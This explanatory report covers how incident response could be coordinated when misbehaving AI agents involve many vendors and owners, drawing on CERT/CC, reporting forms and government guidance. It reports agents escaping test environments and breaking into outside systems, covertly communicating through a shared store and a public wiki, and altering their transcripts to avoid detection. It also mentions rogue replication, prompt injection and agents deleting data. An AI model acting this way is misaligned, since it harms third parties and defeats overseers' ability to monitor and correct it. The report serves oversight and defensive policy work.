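# Coordinating responses to misbehaving AI agents across many vendors and owners

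## Agents, their many owners and the tasks of a response

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Agents sometimes do harmful things that nobody asked for, such as deleting data or entering a stranger's computer. Responding is fairly simple when one company trains the model, writes the software, runs it and is responsible for it. But these roles are often split. One organisation trains the model, volunteers write the program around it, another firm rents out the server, and thousands of people who don't know one another each run the program and give it instructions.

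For almost forty years, computer security has dealt with problems that span organisations. Its institutions include response teams that take in reports, public catalogues of known weaknesses, and rules about who hears of a problem first. These developed around weaknesses in products. The agent incidents of 2026 made it a practical question how much of this system also works for harmful behaviour by agents that have no single owner.

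### What an agent consists of

A language model on its own only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model inside a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. Software called the harness runs this loop. It turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back as text, and can pause for a human's approval. A second layer, the scaffold, connects the model to its tools, files and memory.

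One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that spread very quickly in early 2026. According to the United Nations University blog post *The lobster in the machine*, it runs permanently in the background on the owner's machine, where it reads files, browses the web, sends email and executes commands while the owner sleeps.

Stein (2026) writes in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent's model determines how prone it is to misbehave, and its tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful action. An agent that can only analyse text may mislead its user, but it cannot wipe a disk. Reid and colleagues mention two agents that could delete data. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live production database, and an OpenClaw agent deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director.

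A full description of an agent is therefore long. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) list its functions and permissions, the state of its memory, its tools and their versions, the data it can reach, its software dependencies, its links to other agents, and the messages and logs of the run. They add that agents combine tools, data and sub-agents (agents started by another agent to do part of a task) while running, so the combination behind an incident may never have existed during development or testing.

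### How widely agents are deployed

Little public data exists on where agents run and what they do. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of agent products, identifies basic questions that still lack clear answers, including who develops the most impactful systems and what guardrails those systems have.

Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, counted tools instead of agents. Most large developers support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which anyone can offer a tool to any compatible agent. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. *How are AI Agents used?*, the Institute's summary of the study, reports that over about a year the number of public tools grew from around 5,000 to 177,000, and downloads grew from 80,000 to 14 million. Tools that act on the outside world, rather than read or analyse it,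 rose from 27% of use to 65%. By the end, half of all downloads were of general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a whole browser or computer. Tools for software work account for 90% of downloads, but the number of MCP servers (the small programs that package such tools) able to make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later.

These figures are better evidence of direction than of size, because Stein had download counts for only 3,854 servers, and a download does not show that any agent ever called the tool. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Among consumers, Meta's agent system Muse passed four million users within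 weeks of its September 2026 release (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). Consumers matter out of proportion to their spending because they can install an agent without the risk department review that a company's agent usually has to pass.

### The parties behind an agent

A single agent can involve seven parties. A vendor is the supplier of any part of the agent, whether model, software, hosting or tools. In the table, a trace is the record of an agent's prompts, tool calls and outputs during a run.

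| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the model | Prompts and outputs that pass through its own servers | The model's training and safeguards; who may use the models it serves |
| Maker of the agent software | Its own code and the bug reports it receives | The next version, which each owner still has to install |
| Host: supplies the computer or cloud server | The customer's account, the machine's load and its network traffic | Whether the machine runs and stays connected |
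| Tool provider | Calls to its own tool and the account behind them | How the tool works and whose calls it accepts |
| Owner: runs the agent | Instructions, permissions and, with logging on, the whole trace | Instructions, tools, permissions and choice of model; can switch the agent off |
| User: gives the agent tasks | Their own requests and the results | Their own requests |
| Affected third party: an outsider whom the agent harms | Damage or odd traffic on its own systems | Its own defences |

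One person or company can have several of these roles. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a home computer is its owner, user and host. In a company, the employer is the owner, and the employees who send the agent tasks are users. Government guidance uses fewer, broader roles. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, wrote its advice on agents jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and addresses it to developers, vendors and operators. The operator in that advice is roughly the owner in the table.

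Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, are a large exception to the developer's row. If someone runs one on a home computer, the developer cannot inspect the prompts or close the user's account. Matias and Zhang point out that such models make it harder for developers to observe incidents at all, and conclude that incident reporting should span the whole chain of deployment.

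The maker of the software may not be a company either. In *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, Osawa and Drew report that volunteers still manage the project. The maintainers who appear in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* come from the OpenClaw Foundation, the software company Red Hat and several smaller firms. A complaint about such a program can reach capable people, but no employer can order all of them to deal with it immediately.

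### Four meanings of "no single owner"

The phrase "no single owner" covers four situations, and they need different remedies.

Control may be split along the supply chain. Even when an agent has a known owner, its behaviour may be caused by a part that the owner did not make and cannot inspect. ASD's ACSC gives the example of several agents that jointly approve a payment in error. Each agent made a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so it is hard to say which component or design choice caused the error. Reid and colleagues add that when the agents belong to different organisations, each organisation keeps its own records, and investigators cannot combine them unless the parties have agreed in advance on shared identities and logs. Even the name of the model can be hard to establish from outside. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that people reach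 Anthropic's Claude in many versions, through its website, its programming interface and other firms' products.

Thousands of unconnected owners may run the same program, and each fully controls only their own copy. The same is true of ordinary software, and much of computer security consists of getting a fix to all of these separate owners. Agents also depend on the same few models. Stein warns that a failure in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it.

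Sometimes the owner exists but is unknown or unreachable. A commercial platform can issue identities to the agents it hosts, but a self-hosted agent has nobody to issue one. Reid and colleagues see no incentive for a commercial operator to identify agents it does not control. They cite Moltbook, a social network for agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

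Finally, a running agent may no longer be under anyone's control. In minor cases this is an oversight, as when someone terminates an agent but the sub-agents it started keep running. The more serious case is what Reid and colleagues call rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. They treat it as a risk at the edge of what the deploying organisation can address, but it is no longer pure speculation. Matias and Zhang report that in June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from device to device, and that the worm adapted its strategy as it spread.

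When different vendors supply parts of an agent, they need to share what they know. If the agents belong to thousands of unconnected owners, a message has to reach all of them. If an owner is unknown, someone has to identify them before anything else can start, and if an agent has no controller, only someone other than its owner can stop it. A single incident may require all of these tasks at once.

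Reid and colleagues sort agents by the minimum rules that bind two agents when they meet. Under singular governance, one organisation runs both agents and can impose any rules it likes. Under federated governance, several organisations have accepted common rules, much as airlines fly between countries under the framework of the International Civil Aviation Organization. In open environments, no authority covers both agents, and each side has to treat the other as possibly hostile. With each step, the deploying organisation has less control over the means of preventing or repairing a failure.

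Less of this is happening already than the scheme might suggest. The Gradient Institute consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found two main patterns: internal assistants whose work a person or a program can check, and tightly restricted agents that face customers. Companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, but agents still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. A company can also be wrong to believe it governs its whole system, because the customer it is chatting with may have sent an OpenClaw agent. Companies therefore tend to end up in the open environment without choosing it, mostly through consumers, whose dealings with one another Reid and colleagues left outside their analysis.

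### Flaws, vulnerabilities, incidents and behavioural failures

Security engineers, safety engineers and AI researchers use overlapping terms for what goes wrong. Longpre and colleagues, who built a common reporting form for AI systems, define four of them. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. This is the broadest term because it requires neither malice nor past harm. An incident is a real-world event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Hazard and vulnerability both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second.

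That makes "vulnerability" too broad a term for comparing the two fields. From here on, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to break its security. A behavioural failure is a harmful or unauthorised action that arises from how an agent behaves, whether or not an attacker or a coding error is involved.

An example from ASD's ACSC illustrates the difference between the terms well. An agent whose task is to keep a server running as much as possible disables security updates because they require restarts. The tendency to do so is a flaw. If the agent does it on a real server, against the company's policy, the action is a behavioural failure and there is an incident. No attacker is involved, and all the code may have worked as intended. The server may well have vulnerabilities as a result, but a catalogue of vulnerabilities could list each of them without having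 an entry for the behavioural failure that led to them.

Security reporting fits such cases badly because, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain, it assumes that a malicious person exploits a vulnerability in a system and that the system's operator suffers the harm. Security reports therefore collect a lot of information about the attacker, and the usual remedy is to patch the system. Safety reporting, by contrast, is meant to protect outsiders from the AI system itself.

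The incidents of summer 2026 mixed up these roles. Matias and Zhang recount that OpenAI researchers ran a security evaluation with insufficient safeguards, and the models compromised the systems of another AI company. Other developers then looked and quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. For the affected company, this is an intrusion like any other, but the operator of the models had not intended it. A firm that has suffered a break-in has reasons to ask for help, whereas a firm whose agent broke in somewhere else has reasons to keep quiet. Reid and colleagues expect worries about reputation to continue keeping many agent failures out of public view.

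Prompt injection can also produce incidents with three parties. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent reads them and carries them out. If the agent then damages an outsider's system, the incident involves the attacker, the operator whose agent was misused, and a victim with no connection to either. The incident is a security problem for the operator and a safety problem for the victim, and a reporting channel built for one kind of problem will probably miss the other.

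### A hypothetical case

An invented case helps to compare institutions, because real incidents are messy and many of their details stay private. In this case, an open-source agent program has 10,000 owners. Each owner makes 20 runs a day, a run being one task from start to finish, on models from three developers. The agent does something harmful in 1 run in 50,000, or about four runs a day across all owners. Volunteers maintain the program. Some owners run it at home and others on rented servers, and no list of owners exists.

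The numbers in the example above are made up, but the arrangement it describes is real. *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 on the OpenClaw 2.0 release of 31 August 2026, reports that 933 people contributed to that version, 569 of them for the first time. The program's installer looks for whatever model access the owner already has, whether a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an access key for a model, or a model stored on the computer. Two owners of the same program can therefore run agents on models from different developers, and a third can run an agent whose activity no developer can see.

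The source of the fault in the hypothetical case is deliberately left open. It could be one of the three models, the program, a popular tool, or a combination that no vendor has tested. Repeating the run may not help. ASD's ACSC warns that agents can act differently on identical prompts because of randomness in the model and small changes in context or surroundings. A maintainer who tries to reproduce the failure will most likely see the agent behave correctly.

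### The tasks of a response

Suppose one of those harmful runs wipes a shared folder at a small accounting firm that has never heard of the program. Somebody has to receive the firm's report. In computer security, a response team, often called a CERT or CSIRT, takes reports of security problems and organises the response. The firm can describe its lost files and perhaps an unfamiliar login, but it cannot name the agent, let alone the model.

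The next task is to find who is responsible, first the owner and then the vendors behind the owner. The trace would show much of this, but usually only the owner has it. The problem then needs a name, so that people can tell whether a similar report from a dentist in another country describes the same failure. Security uses CVE identifiers, public catalogue numbers that each refer to one known vulnerability. Someone must also rank the problem against the others waiting, which is hard when the harm occurs in one run in 50,000.

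The next task is to tell the people who need to know. The custom in security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendors privately and publishes later, on an agreed or announced date. Until then, everyone who knows of the problem may agree to keep it secret, an arrangement called an embargo. In the hypothetical case, the vendors alone are three developers, a loose group of volunteers and an unknown number of tool providers and hosts. To get vendors working on one problem, people in security often rely on a coordinator, a neutral body that passes the report between its finder and all the vendors concerned.

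Meanwhile the agents are still running. An owner who answers can stop their agent. If the owner doesn't answer, a host can disconnect the machine, a tool provider can refuse the agent's calls, and, unless the model is open-weight, the developer can close the account. Each of these measures also interrupts the harmless runs, which are 49,999 of every 50,000. The last task is to learn from the event, which depends on what people did in the first hours. For example, an owner who panics and deletes the agent may also delete the trace of what it did.

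## Response teams and where a report goes

In November 1988 nobody had the job of taking a report like the accounting firm's. On the evening of 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that copied itself between Unix computers. It got in by guessing passwords and exploiting bugs in two common programs, one for delivering mail and one for looking up users. The worm deleted nothing, but it kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too busy running copies of it to do other work. A common but very rough estimate is that it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet.

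Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analyzed the worm and had fixes within about a day. Distributing the fixes was harder because they relied on email and the phone numbers they happened to have, and many sites had disconnected from the network to keep the worm out, which also blocked the fixes. On the first night, a friend of Morris anonymously sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but the disrupted network delayed the message until it was of little use.

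Within weeks, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a permanent contact point at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Its staff answered a hotline around the clock, kept lists of experts and vendors, and sent out warnings, but they had no authority over anyone's computers.

Other American agencies soon set up teams for their own networks, each with its own funding, reporting rules and audience. In October 1989 another worm, WANK, spread through computers at NASA and the Department of Energy and replaced their login screens with an anti-nuclear slogan. Several teams worked on it at once but communicated poorly with one another. In 1990 teams from several countries therefore founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. FIRST makes sure that a team in one country knows whom to call in another, but it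 doesn't handle incidents itself. It now has more than 700 member teams.

### National teams and product teams

Each response team serves a defined group of people or organisations, called its constituency. CERT/CC's constituency was at first the whole internet. Germany's research network and Australian universities set up teams in 1993, and Japan followed in 1996. The European Union has required every member state to have at least one team since its 2016 directive on network security. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now acts as the national response team.

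Ordinary response teams protect a company's own computers, so vendors needed a separate team to deal with weaknesses in the products they sell. This product security incident response team (PSIRT) takes reports from outsiders, finds the engineers responsible for the faulty code and tells customers when a fix is ready. Cisco and Microsoft had such teams by the late 1990s, and most large software vendors have one today.

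Together these teams cover ordinary software fairly well, because a victim has a national team and a product has a vendor. They cover the hypothetical agent less well. The accounting firm is in one national team's constituency, and the agent's owner may be in another's. The three developers have security teams, but the volunteers who maintain the agent program may have only a mailbox that somebody checks in the evening.

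### One report on its way through a coordinator

If a researcher finds a weakness in networking code that several vendors use, and one of them doesn't reply to her emails, she can take the problem to CERT/CC.

The researcher begins by filling in a web form. Longpre and colleagues counted 13 required fields and up to 29 in total, including one for whether she has published the problem or plans to. CERT/CC gives the report a tracking number. An analyst then checks that it describes a plausible weakness, that nobody has already handled it, and that it needs a coordinator. If the researcher could report the problem directly to one responsive vendor, CERT/CC will usually suggest that. The analyst may reproduce the problem, but often leaves this to the vendor, who knows the code better.

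Next the analyst contacts the vendors. Finding the right person can take a lot of work, since a small manufacturer may not have a security address. A national team in the manufacturer's country may know somebody there. Since 2020 CERT/CC has tracked its cases on a shared platform called VINCE, where the researcher, the analyst and the invited vendors can discuss the case. Each vendor records whether the weakness affects its products. On the agreed date CERT/CC publishes an advisory with a description of the problem, each vendor's status and instructions for users. It lists any vendor that never answered as "unknown", and that vendor's customers can see this.

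If the accounting firm's report took this route, it would probably fail at validation. Lost files and an unfamiliar login don't point to a weakness in any particular product. Even an analyst who guessed the right program couldn't easily confirm the failure. If one run in 50,000 were harmful, an analyst who repeated the task once a minute, day and night, would wait about five weeks on average to see the failure once.

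### Why vendors cooperate without being forced

CERT/CC can't order a vendor to fix anything. Its influence comes partly from its neutrality. It sells no competing product, so a vendor can discuss an unfixed weakness with it without helping a rival. It is less neutral between countries than between companies, because the American government pays for much of its work.

CERT/CC can also publish without the vendor's consent. The researcher usually has her own copy of the product and can demonstrate the weakness on it, so the vendor can't keep the problem hidden by refusing to talk. Someone who reports an agent's behavioural failure often can't demonstrate it, because they have no copy of the agent and no trace of what it did.

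Cooperation between teams depends largely on people knowing one another. A team that wants to join FIRST needs existing members to sponsor it, and a sponsor normally visits to check that the team has the staff and procedures it claims. Members meet at conferences and later phone each other when something breaks, even in the middle of the night.

They also need a quick way to say how widely a piece of information may be shared. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) does this with a label at the top of a document or email. A British government centre for infrastructure security created it in the early 2000s, and FIRST maintains the current version, which dates from 2022.

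| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals taking part in the exchange |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the American government's guidance on agent incidents, is marked TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may share it. TLP labels are a custom with no legal force of their own, so a team that ignores them mainly risks not being told about the next problem.

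TLP works when someone can list the people who need a warning, but nobody has a list of the hypothetical agent's 10,000 owners. The three developers and the maintainers could discuss the failure under TLP:AMBER. A warning to all owners would have to be TLP:CLEAR, so anyone who wanted to provoke the same failure could also read it.

### Twelve places to report an AI failure

Longpre and colleagues conducted the most detailed survey of where reports about AI go. They compared 12 reporting systems, most of them as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026.

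| Recipient | Problems it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
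| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| 0DIN (Mozilla) | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents already reported elsewhere | 9 | 10 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |
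| AIAAIC | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 9 | 10 | No |
| OECD | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | 29 | No |

Only 3 of the 12 allow anonymous reports. Nine have a route to making a problem public, and eight have some process for sharing reports with other organisations. But there is little sign that developers pass reports to competitors, even when a flaw probably affects the competitors' models too. The figures for CISA may be out of date. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the agency revised its form in November 2026 to cut duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to handle first.

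The accounting firm would find 12 places to report, none of them a good fit. It can't use the four developer forms because it doesn't know whose model was involved. CERT/CC takes reports of vulnerabilities. CISA would accept the event as a break-in, though its form is mainly for organisations in government and critical infrastructure. MITRE ATLAS concentrates on deliberate attacks on AI systems. Some governments use the OECD's reporting framework internally, but it has no form for the public. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC have a broad enough scope, but they are archives. They could record the loss of the files, though the AI Incident Database works mostly from news coverage. Neither has staff whose job is to find the agent's owner and get the agent stopped.

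Longpre and colleagues found that even among AI researchers, many didn't know OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even more didn't know of CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Most forms have a field for the model's name and little else about the system. To find the cause, a developer also needs to know which version of the model the person used, in which country, and how they accessed it. For an agent, the developer also needs to know its harness and tools.

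### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built the FLARE-AI form in response. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics, 9 people from AI developers and 4 from coordination bodies. Security researchers also used early versions to report real flaws they had found. People who file reports wanted a short form, but people who receive them wanted enough detail to act on. Some academics doubted that an outsider could know whether a problem came from the training data or from a system prompt, especially in a closed product.

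Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. The form doesn't accept cases involving such material and directs the reporter to specialised authorities, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which of four kinds of report the person fills in, and the form shows only the relevant fields. Of a maximum of 30 fields, six are required. After the consultation, the designers added an "unknown" option for the AI system so that people who didn't know which model they had dealt with wouldn't have to guess.

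FLARE-AI produces a file that software can read. Reporters can download it without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, or send it simultaneously to recipients they choose from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. Some recipients get the file by email and others through a direct connection between computer systems. If the reporter names a model, FLARE-AI suggests its developer as a recipient. It can also convert the file into formats that CERT/CC and other recipients already use.

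FLARE-AI appears to have a finished reporting form and a partly built delivery network, but it is hard to tell how much of this works today. It has a public demo, and several of the intended recipients have committed to connecting their systems. CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in its development. Longpre and colleagues give no figures for reports delivered or flaws fixed, and they leave the effect on reporting rates and response times to later research.

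Even a complete network would help some reporters more than others. A researcher who discovers that one trick works on five companies' models could inform all five in a single step instead of filling in five forms. But the accounting firm would tick "unknown", so the program would have no developer to suggest. The designers also list flaws that spread through a supply chain as future work, for example when a company builds on someone else's model. And because a shared form doesn't put anyone in charge of the case, several recipients of the same report might each assume that another is dealing with it.

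### Extending response teams to AI

Governments have mostly chosen to add AI to the work of existing teams. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 calls for including AI in existing incident response doctrine in both the public and private sectors. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written at the standards agency NIST, takes that plan as its starting point.

In late 2023, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team alongside CERT/CC to handle vulnerabilities in AI systems in much the same way as other vulnerabilities. In April 2025, CERT/CC published an advisory on two jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that worked on services from several developers. A coordinator can therefore handle reports about a model's behaviour, at least when the finder can repeat the behaviour on demand and show it to each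 vendor.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has published step-by-step playbooks that a company's security staff can follow during an incident. They are designed around attacks such as prompt injection and the poisoning of an agent's memory. This suits security teams well, but the playbooks aren't designed around cases where an agent causes harm without an attacker, such as by wiping a folder.

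Japan's framework starts from failures in the AI system itself. Its AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) defines an AI incident as behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds what an organisation or society will tolerate. It adds that staff often discover such an incident as an ordinary cybersecurity event and only later trace it to AI, which fairly describes the accounting firm's position.

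In the Japanese paper, an organisation's readiness depends on two abilities. Observability is how far staff can follow the system's decisions, internal state and data while it runs, and controllability is how precisely they can limit the damage. Staff who can control the system but not observe it can't find the cause and tend to shut down too much, while those who can only observe it can't stop the failure. The AI Safety Institute wants organisations to work towards both by extending their existing response procedures.

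This is useful advice for a company that runs its own AI system. When an agent has no single owner, one party may be able to see a problem and another to stop it, and the owners, who are best able to do both, may be asleep. The response could fail even if every organisation followed the Japanese framework, because nobody has arranged for the party that sees the problem to call the party that can stop it.

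### The ten American practices

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems, which gave the American agencies a more urgent reason to write guidance. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes were possible.

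In October NIST, NSA and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices. They use "super intelligence" (SI), the American government's new term for advanced AI, and cover five stages:

- Prepare: build technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitors themselves.
- Respond: collect, keep and analyse evidence, and shut down undesired activity.
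- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.
- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

The agencies also define a new kind of event, the SI control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not they harm an outsider. The AI system itself causes a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident happens to a computer system or its data. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without breaching computer security. The agencies also define near-misses, which security reporting often leaves out.

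The agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed actions, so those actions alone don't meet the definition of a control incident. Someone whose files are gone can't tell whether prompt injection was the cause, so a team that takes reports from victims would have to accept both kinds of report and sort them later.

For an affected third party, the most useful item is the short recommendation that organisations create channels for outsiders to report control incidents. An AI company that follows it would have somewhere to send the accounting firm's report, even though the report contains no vulnerability. But the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and possibly for others that deploy them. They suit cases like the summer's test escapes, in which one company generally trained the model, ran the agents and held the records, but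 are much less useful to 10,000 private owners.

Johnson describes critics who complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research for investigations, and who ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. One plausible reason is that ordinary responders are good at reconstructing how an intruder moved through a network, but few have practice working out why a model did something. Investigations will probably need both kinds of expertise for some time. The agencies recommend independent auditors but don't specify which kind of firm should do the job.

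### Hotlines for agents

Often only another agent sees an agent misbehave. In September 2026, two hotlines let agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026).

The best evidence on whether agents would use a hotline comes from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that summer, mentioned earlier. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) analyses it using published investigations. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to write to one another through a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in. Some refused to join or objected. Only a handful considered alerting a person, and none did. A hotline would have given those few a place to report, but the great majority never looked for help.

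Reports that did arrive would need careful checking. Any agent in the group could post under any name, and at least one impersonated another by accident. About 19 agents published cryptographic keys so others could verify who sent a message, but as Simon points out, a signature doesn't make the message true. The agents shared a false belief that a grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they kept confirming it to one another. At least a fifth showed interest in altering their transcripts, and the investigators found successful alterations in about 7% of those they examined. Hotline staff may therefore receive many reports that agree but come from a single mistaken source, with attached records that the reporting agent has changed. Agents' reports could still be useful as an early alarm, as long as a person then checks them against logs the agents couldn't edit.

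### Would a coordinating authority help?

Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and used to study communication in disasters, thinks the organisations behind the agents also coordinated badly. He examines the Hugging Face case and another in which OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to a dormant German programming wiki. News of the two incidents came out late and unevenly. OpenAI then published its own framework for disclosing such behaviour, but it doesn't bind the other companies an incident affects.

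Simon's remedy draws on two precedents. Israeli and Jordanian emergency workers agreed on a joint procedure for using social media in a shared disaster, although neither side could command the other. In a 2025 paper on large cyber-attacks against states, Simon and Haklai called for a designated coordinating authority, shared evidence and standing arrangements between public and private bodies. For AI, Simon wants laboratories, cloud providers and regulators to build a procedure by consensus. It would include a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of evidence and agreed terms for independent access to it. He presents the coordinating authority as a precedent for this structure but doesn't say which body should take the role or what powers it should have.

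The disaster evidence supports the idea only weakly. In one of Simon's exercises, a rescue team that used social media found 95.45% of the simulated casualties, against 86.36% for a team using conventional methods alone. Those percentages fit 21 and 19 casualties out of 22, a difference of two people. Simon uses them only to show that coordination can help. Both teams also wanted to find everyone, whereas an AI company whose agent has broken into a stranger's system may prefer that nobody finds out.

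Access to evidence is the larger difficulty. METR and Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. It let them quote at most thirty verbatim snippets of the model's reasoning. The fullest records remain sealed, and OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. CERT/CC can press a software vendor because the finder of a bug usually has independent proof. A coordinator for agents would depend on the developer to provide most of the proof and to switch off the model. Companies might promise access by consensus, but the coordinator would need a contract or a law to hold a company to that promise once the evidence became embarrassing.

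A national response team would also have trouble finding qualified staff. The Hugging Face records were so extensive that the investigators used language models to analyse much of them, though they openly doubted the models' reliability. A national team would need the same tools, and people who could notice when the tools were wrong. Those people would still be scarce if a new authority were created, and AI companies would be competing to hire them.

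The case for a coordinator is stronger for ordinary failures than for the spectacular ones that prompted the proposal. When OpenAI's own agents escape, OpenAI can investigate without a coordinator. In the hypothetical case, each of three developers may have part of the activity in its logs but no reason to look, and the accounting firm can't approach them because it doesn't know they are involved. A coordinator with a standing arrangement could send all three the same request on the same day and match the firm's report with the dentist's. The request would have to include something the developers can search for, such as the time of the unfamiliar login and the network address it came from.

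## Finding out who is responsible for an agent

The network address in the accounting firm's log is a useful lead because every public internet address belongs to a block registered to an organisation. Five regional registries allocate these blocks, and anyone can search their databases for the organisation's name and, usually, an email address for reporting abuse.

That organisation is probably a hosting company or an internet provider, and only its staff can tell which customer was using the IP address at the time. Home IP addresses change, and several customers may share one, so the staff need the exact time and sometimes a port number to tell apart the connections from a shared address. They may forward the complaint to the customer, but they normally won't tell the firm who the customer is without a court order.

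### Contacts for domains and vendors

Domain names such as example.com also have registries, whose entries used to show the owner's name, email address and phone number. When Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, registrars (the companies that sell domain names) began hiding these details for most private owners, but they must still provide a web form or forwarding address for contacting the owner.

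Someone who knows the domain can also guess an address. RFC 2142, an internet standard from 1997, sets out names for common mailboxes. Mail to "abuse" at a company's domain should reach the people who handle complaints about its users, and mail to "security" should reach its security staff. But some companies never create these mailboxes, and others let them fill up with spam.

RFC 9116 added a more dependable method in 2022. A website's operator puts a file called security.txt in a fixed place on the site. The file lists at least one contact and an expiry date, so readers can tell when the information is stale. It is meant for people who have found a vulnerability, so an engineer who reads mail sent to that contact may not know what to do about an agent that deleted someone's folder.

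For products, coordinators such as CERT/CC keep lists of vendor contacts built up over years of cases. If a vendor doesn't reply, the coordinator can still publish. If the vendor has gone out of business, an analyst looks for a company that bought the product. Often there isn't one, so the advisory tells users to replace the product or disconnect it.

This last resort works because users know which products they own. The accounting firm doesn't own the agent, so an advisory would help only if the agent's unknown owner happened to read it.

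### Whose agents were on the German wiki?

The case of DseWiki, a dormant programming wiki that Simon examined, shows how outsiders can trace agents when the company running them has said nothing. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, but in 2026 agents made about 17,000, mostly to trade answers to timed research tasks. Most of the dates below come from Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The date of the discovery comes from TechSpot.

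| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on a different wiki |
| 24 May | Agents make their first edits on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the edits and starts deleting them |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice the deletions and make backup copies of pages |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco first browse the site |
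| 22 June | The editing stops |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on another topic |
| Late August | Outside researchers discover the activity |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |
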